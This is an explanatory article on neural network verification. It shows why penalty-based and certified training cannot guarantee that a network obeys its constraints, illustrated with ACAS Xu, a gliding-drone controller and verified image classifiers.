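# Why regularised training and certified training cannot guarantee that a trained network satisfies its constraints

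## What it would take to guarantee a constraint

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from data, so they can handle tasks that nobody knows how to specify in code, such as reading handwriting. But they are hard to trust when a rule must never be broken. For example, a collision-avoidance system should never report a clear path when another aircraft is approaching head-on. Researchers can change the training to make the network more likely to follow the rule, or they can try to prove that the trained network always follows it. These approaches are easy to confuse because many training methods use formulas and arithmetic taken from proof methods.

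A network is a function f that maps one list of numbers to another. The inputs pass through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, x). A ReLU node is called "active" when it passes a positive value through unchanged and "inactive" when it turns a negative value into zero.

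*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to train a network, which means setting its weights. Developers collect pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. For classifiers the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which is zero when that probability is 1 and about 0.69 when it is one half. Gradient descent then computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. No step in this procedure uses the constraint. Ślusarz and colleagues consider this the biggest obstacle to verification, because most networks do not learn the desired property from the data,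 and a verifier cannot prove a property that the network does not have.

### The general form of a constraint

Most of the rules in this field fit one template, which Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write as:

for all x: P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here P defines a region of inputs and Q describes the acceptable outputs. The words "for all" make the statement hard to guarantee, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and a single point with an unacceptable output makes the statement false.

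Robustness is the most studied example. For an image x₀ of a handwritten seven, P(x) holds if every pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by at most a small amount ε, and Q holds if the network classifies x as a seven. In some papers, Q instead holds if the output scores change by at most δ.

The aircraft example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements (the distance and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, and the two speeds) and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) sets out ten rules for these networks. One of them covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800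 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with the intruder above 960 feet per second and the system's own aircraft above 980. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A monotonicity constraint relates the network's outputs on two inputs. For example, a model that estimates a machine's remaining life should not raise its estimate as the machine wears out. *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) extends the template to such rules by letting P and Q refer to several inputs and their outputs at once. Monotonicity can then be written as the rule that if x′ is no greater than x″, then f(x′) is no greater than f(x″). A verifier can treat the pair as one larger input and run two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of nodes.

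These rules also differ in scope. The robustness rule is a local constraint because its region is a small cube around one data point. The aircraft rule is a global constraint because engineers set its region from the meaning of the measurements, without using any data. A proof of robustness for ten thousand test images covers only the ten thousand cubes around them, and new images may fall outside those cubes. A proof of the aircraft rule covers every encounter in the stated range. Global rules are often harder to prove because their regions are larger and not tied to a data point.

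### Why a good score is not a proof

A guarantee here means a proof that a particular network, with its final weights, satisfies the constraint on every input in the region. Francobaldi and colleagues describe this as showing that no counterexample exists. The usual evidence that a network works well does not provide such a proof.

A network can have a low average loss and still violate its constraint. If 999 examples have a loss of zero and one has a loss of 10, the average is only 0.01. A high test score is also compatible with a violation, and it covers only a finite list of inputs. More testing reduces the gaps between tested inputs but cannot eliminate them. Earlier certification work on the aircraft system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Katz and colleagues judged even this insufficient to show that a continuous function has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

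Random testing can miss most violations of a constraint, as an experiment by Flinkow and colleagues shows. They trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.30% of test images correctly. They then tested whether its output scores changed by no more than 0.05 when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.3. With one random perturbation per test image, the constraint held in 85.64% of cases. When they searched for a perturbation that violated the constraint, they found one for all but 0.49% of the images. That 0.49% is the attack-tested satisfaction, the share of test points at which an attack finds no violation (called constraint security in the paper).

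### How an attack searches

The search in that experiment was a version of projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. PGD holds the weights still and changes the input to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for this purpose. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the region.
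2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any coordinate that has left the region to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then restart from other random points and keep the worst input found.

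In symbols, the update is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel started at 0.50 and may move by up to 0.30, so it must stay between 0.20 and 0.80. If it is now at 0.75, a step of α = 0.10 raises it to 0.85, and the projection returns it to 0.80.

If PGD finds an input that breaks the rule, anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on it. If it finds none, the rule may hold, or the search may have missed a violation. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that such misses are uncommon on image classifiers. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that they had not ruled out isolated peaks with a much higher loss.

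Such peaks are easy to build. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, three ReLU nodes, and the output

g(x) = 4000 × [ReLU(x − 0.7) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.7005) + ReLU(x − 0.701)].

Suppose a network's output is zero everywhere except for inputs between 0.700 and 0.701, where it rises to a peak of 2 and falls again. The rule is that the output stays below 1, and PGD searches for a violation by trying to increase the output. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so PGD stays wherever it starts. A random start lands on the peak once in 2,000 tries, so 30 restarts have about a 1.5% chance of reaching it. The attack will almost always return a worst value of 0, even though the network breaks the rule. Nobody would train this network on purpose, but that result is the same as it would be for a network that satisfies the rule.

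### Attack, true worst case and relaxation

Another approach is to bound the network's outputs over the whole region instead of searching within it. A relaxation replaces the exact set of outputs the network can produce on the region with a larger set that contains it and is easier to compute. If every element of the larger set satisfies the constraint, so does every output the network can produce on the region.

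In the three-node example, the simplest relaxation treats each node separately. Over the whole input range, the nodes have a minimum of 0 and maximums of 0.3, 0.2995 and 0.299. The relaxed output is highest when the two nodes with a positive sign are at their maximum and the node with a negative sign is at zero, which gives 4000 × (0.3 + 0.299) = 2,396. No input produces this combination, because any x large enough to maximise the positive nodes also activates the negative one. The true maximum is 2, so the bound is valid but very loose, while the attack's estimate of 0 is too low.

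The same ordering holds for any network, region and loss of the usual kind. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets it out for robust classification:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a relaxation

Almost every dispute about what a training method delivers depends on which of these quantities was measured. A low enough value on the right proves the constraint because the middle value cannot exceed it, whereas the middle value can be far above a low value on the left. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, a value on the right below 0.69 is low enough, because the correct class then has a probability above one half at every point of the region and no other class can overtake it. A violation on the left disproves the constraint, but a high value on the right may only mean that the relaxation is loose.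 In the example, the relaxation proves that the output stays below 3,000 but cannot prove that it stays below 3, though both are true.

A proof also applies only within the region it covers. Katz and colleagues checked robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one aircraft network. At one input, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the measurements, as scaled for the network, alters the advisory, but they also found a change of at most 0.05 that does.

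### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is a program that takes a fixed network and a constraint and tries to determine whether the constraint holds. It may prove the constraint, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided. An incomplete verifier uses only a relaxation, and may leave a true constraint undecided however long it runs. A complete verifier always reaches a decision given enough time, though in practice users set a time limit. For robust classification, certified accuracy is the share of test points at which a verifier proves the constraint. Verified satisfaction is the same measure for constraints in general.

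Reluplex was one of the first complete verifiers to handle networks of several hundred nodes. Katz and colleagues' results on the aircraft networks include all three outcomes.

| Rule | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays at or below 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
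| Intruder ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: the best advisory is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each number is a count of networks, and each rule applied to a different selection of the 45. On reflection, the researchers judged the behaviour behind the 35 refutations acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A refutation can therefore result from a badly chosen rule as well as from a fault in the network. The 41 proofs in the top row took about four and a half days of computing in total.

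A complete verifier gets exact answers by splitting the problem into cases. Once each ReLU node is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and linear problems are easy to solve. The three-node example has eight combinations of active and inactive nodes, of which only four can occur. In each of the four, the output is a straight line, so its highest value lies at an endpoint, and comparing the endpoints gives the true maximum of 2. This proves that the output stays below 3 and refutes the claim that it stays below 1. A network with n nodes has up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 nodes of an aircraft network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may end up considering all of them. Reluplex delays splitting for as long as it can, and has often needed to split on only about a tenth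 of the nodes.

No improvement in engineering is likely to remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that avoids explosive growth on the hardest instances. Their argument turns a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and asks whether some assignment makes at least one term true in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU node computes whether a clause holds:

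y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

A clause's result is 1 if any of its terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of the results for n clauses, which reaches n only if every clause holds. The constraint "the output always stays below n" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

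Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out two gaps in the original proof. It did not bound the size of the counterexample that a checker would have to read, and its method for forcing real-valued inputs towards 0 or 1 did not work as intended. They repaired both gaps, confirmed the result, and showed that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

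Proving a constraint is harder than refuting it, because a refutation needs only one counterexample, while a proof must account for the entire region. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) finds that attacks, which search for counterexamples, are usually more effective than case-splitting at refutation. But attacks can never prove that a constraint holds. Sälzer and Lange write that attack-based methods and testing "cannot guarantee the absence of errors".

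### Two ways of training towards a constraint

Regularised training, or penalty training, minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty that grows as the network violates the rule. A differentiable logic, a set of rules for turning a formula into a number, supplies the penalty. In the version that Flinkow and colleagues use, PGD first looks for the input in the region with the largest penalty, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty there. The method accepts almost any rule that fits the template. However, the optimiser can accept some violation in exchange for a better fit to the data, and a penalty of zero at the points PGD visited is only a lower bound on the largest penalty in the region. Many researchers therefore pair the penalty with a separate check. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes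 "continuous verification", in which one formula serves first as the training penalty and then as the statement a verifier tries to prove or refute.

Adversarial and certified training change the main loss itself. The ideal, which Mądry and colleagues formulated, is to choose the weights that minimise the average over the training examples of the worst loss in the region around each one. Computing that worst loss exactly is as hard as verification, so both methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input that PGD finds, on the left of the inequality. Certified training uses a bound from a relaxation, on the right, often by passing an interval of possible values through each layer, or else it mixes the bound with an attack. Although certified training uses upper bounds on the worst loss, it doesn't prove that the final network satisfies the constraint. It lowers an average,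 which can be small while some individual bounds remain too high. Its bounds concern the training examples, whereas users care about new inputs. Every training step also changes the weights, so a bound from an earlier step doesn't apply to the final network. Somebody still has to verify that network by computing the bound for the region in question from the final weights and checking whether it is low enough.

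These methods do not guarantee that a network satisfies its constraint, but the network may still satisfy it. Developers trained the aircraft networks to stand in for a lookup table, yet Katz and colleagues proved the rule about an approaching intruder for all 42 networks on which they tested it. However, 35 of those 42 networks violate the rule that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory for a distant, slower intruder.

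## A drone controller trained with penalties for breaking its rules

Engineers want to build centimetre-scale drones that carry weather or pollution sensors and glide steadily over long distances, like the winged seeds of the Javan cucumber. Flinkow and colleagues tried regularised training on a simulated drone of this kind. The network is small and its rules are easy to read, so the whole method is easy to follow.

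The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass, which tips its nose up or down. It has to descend along the line y = −x, losing one metre of height for every metre it travels forward. A network reads six measurements: two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change, and the horizontal and vertical position. It returns a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. Values above 0.187 pitch the drone down, and lower values pitch it up. The network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU nodes, and training adjusts its 2,561 weights and constants.

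Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues describe the same drone in more detail in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025). They simulated nine flights under a conventional controller they had tuned by hand, and recorded 24 of its decisions on each flight. Their networks learn to imitate these 216 decisions.

### Four rules for staying on course

Flinkow and colleagues wrote four rules. Each one applies to a region of inputs that depends on a data point x₀.

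| Rule | When it applies | What the output must be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone is at least 2 metres above the line | At least 0.187 (pitch down) |
| 2 | The drone is within 2 metres of the line and its pitch angle is between −0.786 and −0.747 radians | Between 0.184 and 0.19 |
| 3 | The drone is up to 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast | At most 0.187 (pitch up) |
| 4 | The drone is within 2 metres of the line | Different from the output at x₀ by at most 0.3 times the distance between the two inputs |

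Rule 4 is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply the output can change. Rule 3 describes behaviour that, according to Kessler and colleagues, does not appear in the training data. Imitating the data, even perfectly, would therefore not make a network obey the rule.

The regions are more complicated than they appear in the table. The search for violations needs a box, with a fixed lower and upper limit for each measurement. "Above the line" is not a box, because it compares the drone's height with its horizontal position. Flinkow and colleagues therefore take the horizontal position from x₀. If x₀ is 30 metres along, "at least 2 metres above the line" becomes "at a height of at least −28 metres". But the condition as printed doesn't limit the drone's own horizontal position, so the box includes a drone that is 1 metre along at a height of −20 metres. That drone is 19 metres below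 the line, yet rule 1 requires it to pitch down further. Even proving the boxed rule would therefore not prove the rule the engineers intended.

Rule 3 also seems to contain a misprint. The paper defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the forward velocity in the data never falls below 0.97. As printed, the condition excludes every input, so every network would satisfy the rule. Kessler and colleagues put the same limit on the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04, and this is presumably the intended condition.

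### Turning a formula into a penalty

Gradient descent needs a number to reduce, so a differentiable logic has to turn each rule into one. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, designed a logic for this purpose, in which zero means "true" and larger numbers mean worse violations. Its main definitions are:

- t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which t is too large.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties.
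- "A or B" becomes the product of the two penalties.

Penalties are never negative, so the sum of two penalties is zero only when both are zero, which makes it suitable for "and". Their product is zero when either one is zero, which makes it suitable for "or". An overview table in the drone paper swaps the two operations. That cannot be right when zero means "true", because "A and B" would then count as satisfied whenever A alone held.

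Rule 2 requires 0.184 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 0.19, so its DL2 penalty is

max(0.184 − f(x), 0) + max(f(x) − 0.19, 0).

If the network returns 0.192, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.002, so the penalty is 0.002. If it returns 0.187, both terms are 0.

DL2 has no operation for "not", so it rewrites negations as comparisons. The opposite of rule 2 becomes "f(x) < 0.184 or f(x) > 0.19". At an output of 0.187, the loss for this opposite statement is 0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009. (A strict inequality also adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are exactly equal.) Fischer and colleagues proved that the loss is zero exactly when the formula is true, but this holds for one input at a time, so a zero at one point of a region doesn't show that the formula is true in the rest of the region.

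Fuzzy logics use degrees of truth between 0 (false) and 1 (true). In Gödel logic, "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees, "A or B" has the larger, and "not A" has one minus the degree of A. Suppose, for example, that a comparison has degree 1 when it holds and loses 0.1 for every 0.001 of violation. At an output of 0.192, the lower limit in rule 2 then has degree 1 and the upper limit has degree 0.8. The whole rule has degree min(1, 0.8) = 0.8, and training can use 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 as the penalty.

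Other fuzzy logics treat "and" differently. For degrees of 0.8 and 0.5, Gödel logic gives 0.5, product logic gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. But when one part has degree 1, they all give the degree of the other part. This is always the case for rule 2, because an output cannot be both below 0.184 and above 0.19, so the fuzzy logics should all produce the same penalty. That probably explains why three of the four that Flinkow and colleagues tried on rule 2 had the same attack result and almost identical errors. The explanation is incomplete, because the same argument applies to the fourth, Yager logic, yet its results were slightly different.

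Gödel's minimum depends only on the least satisfied part of a rule, so the other parts contribute nothing to the gradient. DL2's sum responds to every part, but writing the same condition twice doubles its penalty. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* cites a theorem that no way of combining two numbers can always respond to both, leave a condition's value unchanged when it is repeated, and give the same result however three conditions are grouped.

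### The combined objective

The network's weights are chosen to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

λ × (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) × (largest penalty in the region).

The prediction loss measures how well the network imitates the recorded decisions. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between imitation and the rule. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of examples and compute the prediction loss.
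2. Build the box for each example, and use PGD to search it for the input with the largest penalty.
3. Compute the penalty at the inputs that the search returns.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the weighted sum.

For the drone, the search used a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adapts its step size. It took 50 steps from each of 80 random starting points.

The second step only approximates the largest penalty, and the form of the penalty makes the search harder. Wherever the rule holds, the penalty is constant at zero, so the gradient gives no direction towards a violation. A search that follows this gradient makes progress only if it starts at an input that already breaks the rule. Fischer and colleagues' original method avoids this problem by minimising the loss of the opposite statement. For rule 1, the opposite is "f(x) < 0.187", with a loss of max(f(x) − 0.187, 0). At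 an output of 0.190 this loss is 0.003, and reducing it moves the input towards a violation. They still describe the result as approximate, because gradient descent may stop before it reaches a violation.

The gradients of the two losses can also differ greatly in size. If the network's output misses its target by 0.0004, the slope of the squared error is 0.0008, but the slope of the DL2 penalty is 1 wherever the output breaks a limit, however slightly. With equal weights, the penalty would influence training far more than the data would. Flinkow and colleagues therefore use GradNorm, an algorithm that readjusts the weights during training to balance the two gradients. *Quantitative Linear Logic* describes a more direct method, which makes the penalty's weight proportional to the size of the prediction gradient divided by the size of the penalty gradient.

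### What the trained networks achieved

Flinkow and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of rule and logic, and compared these networks with a baseline trained on the data alone. They measured error as the root mean square difference between the network's output and the recorded decision. For each test point, they also tested the rule on two inputs from the point's box, one chosen at random and one found using PGD.

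| Rule | Training | Error (thousandths) | Rule holds on random inputs | Rule holds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data only | 0.36 | 96.88% | 34.38% |
| 1 | DL2 | 0.66 | 100% | 98.44% |
| 1 | Fuzzy | 0.69 | 100% | 98.44% |
| 2 | Data only | 0.36 | 23.44% | 0% |
| 2 | DL2 | 1.04 | 100% | 95.31% |
| 2 | Fuzzy (Gödel) | 1.08 | 100% | 82.81% |
| 3 | Data only | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | DL2 | 1.23 | 100% | 95.31% |
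| 3 | Fuzzy | 1.16 | 100% | 92.19% |
| 4 | Data only | 0.36 | 57.81% | 0% |
| 4 | DL2 | 1.85 | 100% | 71.88% |
| 4 | Fuzzy | 2.17 | 100% | 93.75% |

The penalties clearly improved compliance. On rule 3, where the training data didn't help, the satisfaction rate under attack rose from zero to above 90%. But every network in the table broke its rule on at least one input, including all those with a perfect score on random inputs.

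The paper does not state the number of test points, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so there were most likely 64. If so, a score of 98.44% means one failure, and the two logics differ by only two test points on rule 3. The gaps on rules 2 and 4 are larger, but they favour different logics, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. These figures are not strong evidence that either logic is better.

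The DL2 result for rule 4 shows that the random test can be misleading. The network passed on all 64 random inputs but failed under attack at 18 of the 64 points. Violations filling just 0.4% of each box would be enough to produce this gap. The 64 random inputs would miss all of them about three times in four. The attack starts from 80 random points in every box, so even if the gradient didn't help, it would find a violation in about 27% of the boxes, close to the observed 28%.

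Satisfying the rules also made the controllers less accurate. On rule 4, the DL2 error is about five times the baseline's, and the fuzzy error is six times. As a share of the outputs' range, which is only 0.012, the error rose from about 3% to 15% with DL2 and 18% with fuzzy.

It is possible to satisfy all four rules at once. A controller that always returns 0.187 does so, as anyone can prove from the table of rules. That controller would be useless because it never steers, and the prediction loss keeps training away from such solutions.

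Flinkow and colleagues did not run a verifier on these networks, and write that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees". The attack may have missed violations even at the 46 test points where the DL2 network withstood it on rule 4. Kessler and colleagues ran a verifier on smaller networks trained with these penalties, but could prove the pitch-down rule only for drones at least 27 metres above the line, instead of 2.

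The same method gave similar results on the MNIST rule described earlier, which limits how far the output scores may move when the pixels change.

| Training | Correct classifications | Rule holds on random inputs | Rule holds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| Fuzzy | 87.48% | 99.28% | 93.04% |

Training with DL2 raised the share of test images on which the rule held under attack by almost 92 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about two points. The fuzzy logic raised that share slightly more, but its network misclassified one image in eight. The attack still made the DL2 network break the rule on 762 of the 10,000 MNIST test images. These scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose whichever of the last ten passes through the data had the highest product of the three test scores. The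 rule also does not mention the correct digit, so a network that gives every image the same outputs would satisfy it perfectly.

A penalty sometimes increases accuracy instead of reducing it. Fischer and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using labels for only a fifth of the images. Their rule required the total probability of a group of related classes, such as baby, boy, girl, man and woman, to be either very low or very high. They applied the penalty to unlabelled images. The share of test images that satisfied the rule rose from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy rose from 45.20% to 47.40%. The rule supplied information that the few labels did not.

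Other rules were much harder to learn. One required the network's probabilities for a blend of two MNIST images to be close to the same blend of its probabilities for the two originals. Training with the penalty raised satisfaction of this rule from 17.58% to only 42.19%. Rules that needed a search through a region made each pass through the data roughly ten times slower.

### Why a larger penalty may not be enough

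A problem with a single trainable weight, w, shows how an optimiser can settle on a value that breaks a rule. Suppose the data loss is (w − 2)², which is lowest at w = 2, and the rule is w ≤ 1. Let μ be the ratio of the penalty's coefficient to the data loss's coefficient, which is (1 − λ)/λ in the drone objective.

With a squared penalty, training minimises

(w − 2)² + μ × max(0, w − 1)².

Above w = 1, the slope is 2(w − 2) + 2μ(w − 1), which is zero at w = 1 + 1/(1 + μ). Setting μ to 1 gives w = 1.5, setting it to 9 gives 1.1, and setting it to 99 gives 1.01. The violation shrinks but never disappears, because the slope of the squared penalty falls to zero as w approaches 1, while the data loss still decreases as w increases.

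With a linear penalty, training minimises

(w − 2)² + μ × max(0, w − 1).

The slope above w = 1 is now 2(w − 2) + μ. For μ below 2, the minimum is at w = 2 − μ/2, which still breaks the rule. For μ of 2 or more, the minimum is exactly w = 1. DL2's penalty for "≤" is linear in the size of the violation, so a large enough weight would enforce the rule in this problem.

The threshold is 2 because the data loss falls with a slope of 2 at w = 1. In a real network, the threshold depends on the data, the rule and all the other weights, and developers do not know it in advance. Balancing the gradients does not find it either. If the linear penalty's gradient is exactly as large as that of the data loss, the two cancel everywhere between w = 1 and w = 2, and training stops at whatever value w has reached in that range. Gradients in a network with thousands of weights seldom oppose each other so exactly,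 so training can still make progress, but a penalty weight that balances the gradients may not enforce the rule.

Even with a sufficient penalty weight, gradient descent may not settle at the minimum. With μ = 4, a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of w = 1, the first three steps take w to 1.2, 0.96 and 1.168. Because w keeps jumping across the limit, whether its final value obeys the rule depends on when training stops. Smaller steps reduce the jumps, but someone still has to check the final value, which is trivial for one weight and one inequality but for a network means solving the verification problem.

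### Violations between the tested points

The previous example assumes that training can measure the violation. It can also reach a penalty of exactly zero and still leave the rule broken, because it computes the penalty only at certain inputs. Suppose the rule is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 1, and training tests it at 0, 0.5 and 1. Consider the function

f(x) = 0.9 + max(0, 0.3 − 3|x − 0.25|).

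The function's value is 0.9 at all three points, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. But the function reaches 1.2 at x = 0.25 and breaks the rule everywhere between about 0.183 and 0.317. Three ReLU nodes are enough to build this function. Increasing the penalty's weight would not help, because the weight multiplies a penalty of zero.

More test points would catch this particular bump. Nine evenly spaced points are 0.125 apart, which is less than the width of the violation, so at least one must fall inside it. With six inputs, as in the drone controller, a grid with the same spacing has 9⁶ = 531,441 points, and catching a narrower bump would require more.

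Random starting points have the same difficulty. In one dimension, the violation fills 13% of the range, so 80 random starts would almost certainly hit it. A violation that fills 13% of the range in each of six dimensions takes up less than six millionths of the volume. If the penalty is flat elsewhere, 80 starts have about one chance in 2,200 of finding it. Ruling out such a violation would require a proven limit on how much the output can change between tested points.

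### A claim that exact constraints are almost never learned

*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that gradient descent will almost surely miss any network that satisfies a constraint exactly, unless the architecture enforces the constraint. The preprint was posted in July 2026 and is marked as not peer-reviewed.

The result applies only to constraints that are equations, of the form g(f(x)) = 0 for every input x. An example is the requirement that a classifier's probabilities add up to 1. It also makes several assumptions about the network and its training:

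- The network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent converges to a perfect fit.
- Its activation functions are "real-analytic", a strong form of smoothness that includes the sigmoid but excludes ReLU.
- The set of weights that fit the data perfectly is connected, meaning it forms a single piece. The preprint acknowledges that this is not true for every dataset.

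The argument relies on the fact that a real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, such as isolated points or a curve. For fixed weights, a network therefore satisfies the equation everywhere or violates it at almost every input. The preprint's next step concerns the weights that fit the data perfectly. The network is flexible enough to fit the data and still violate the equation at some further input, so the violation there is nonzero for at least some of these weights. By the same property of real-analytic functions, the weights that satisfy the equation take up no volume among those that fit the data.

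The preprint's conclusion may be true, but the final step of its argument, from this result to gradient descent, has a gap. The preprint cites a theorem that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids any given set with no volume after any finite number of steps. It then extends this to the point where gradient descent converges. The theorem doesn't imply the extension, because the preprint assumes that gradient descent converges to a perfect fit, and the perfect fits also take up no volume among all possible weights. Similarly, gradient descent on w² from a random start with a small step size is almost surely not at zero after any finite number of steps, yet it converges to zero. The preprint supports the extension by citing work on how gradient descent avoids unstable saddle points, but the perfect fits that satisfy the constraint are minima, so it's not clear that the same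 reasoning applies.

Even a complete proof would not cover the drone controller, because its network uses ReLU, its training includes a penalty, and its rules are inequalities. Unlike equations, inequalities can leave room for error. For example, a controller that always returns 0.19 satisfies rule 1 with 0.003 to spare. Small changes to any of its weights keep the output above 0.187 throughout the box, so the set of weights that satisfy rule 1 has nonzero volume, and gradient descent can end in it.

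## Penalty-trained networks put to a verifier

Flinkow and colleagues attacked their drone controllers but did not verify them. In a May 2026 paper, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci, Komendantskaya and Monahan did both with small image classifiers. They trained the networks with seven differentiable logics, including their own Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), then attacked them and ran a complete verifier on them. On one rule, networks trained with DL2 withstood the attack for 99.8% of test images, but the verifier proved the rule for only 31.0% of the images it examined and found violations for almost a third.

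### Three datasets and four rules

The researchers used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a small dataset of their own. Fashion-MNIST shows clothing, shoes and bags in the same format as MNIST, and both datasets have 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The researchers' own dataset has 340 colour photographs of dice, including 68 for testing. Each photograph shows three faces, which the network has to identify.

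Each rule must hold for every image in a cube around the original, where no pixel changes by more than ε:

- **Clothing/footwear** (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1). If the picture shows a garment, the score of its class must be at least as high as the score of every type of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The network may still mistake a shirt for a coat.
- **Score threshold** (MNIST, ε = 0.1). The correct digit must score at least 0.7. The paper calls this "strong classification robustness", although another digit may score higher.
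- **Correct digit** (MNIST, ε = 0.2). The correct digit must score at least as high as every other digit. The paper's name for this is "classification robustness".
- **Opposite faces** (dice, ε = 4/255). The network must predict exactly one face from each pair of opposite faces.

The researchers kept the networks very small because verification is slow, and used the same training settings for every logic. They did each training run with five random seeds and reported averages. The verifier, Marabou, checked a fixed random subset of the test set, with a limit of 30 seconds per image. The paper does not give the size of the subset, but almost all the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST percentages are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 100 images for each of five networks. Training all the networks took about 3 days and 17 hours of computing, and verifying them took 8 days and 19 hours.

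The researchers used the training value of ε for both the attack and the verifier, so both searched the same cubes and any difference between the two scores does not come from the regions. The attack covered the whole test set instead of the verifier's subset, but sampling alone could not produce gaps as large as those below.

### What the verifier found

The table shows the main results. "Refuted" is 100% minus the proved and undecided shares. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) designed STL, a logic for training robots, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*.

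| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Holds under attack | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing/footwear | Data only | 87.4% | 35.8% | 19.0% | 79.2% | 1.8% |
| Clothing/footwear | DL2 | 86.9% | 99.8% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 36.6% |
| Clothing/footwear | STL | 87.2% | 99.8% | 25.8% | 39.2% | 35.0% |
| Clothing/footwear | QLL | 85.2% | 99.0% | 87.2% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Score threshold | Data only | 97.6% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 83.8% | 14.2% |
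| Score threshold | DL2 | 97.6% | 100.0% | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Score threshold | STL or QLL | 97.5% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Correct digit | Data only | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Correct digit | DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| Correct digit | Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Correct digit | STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
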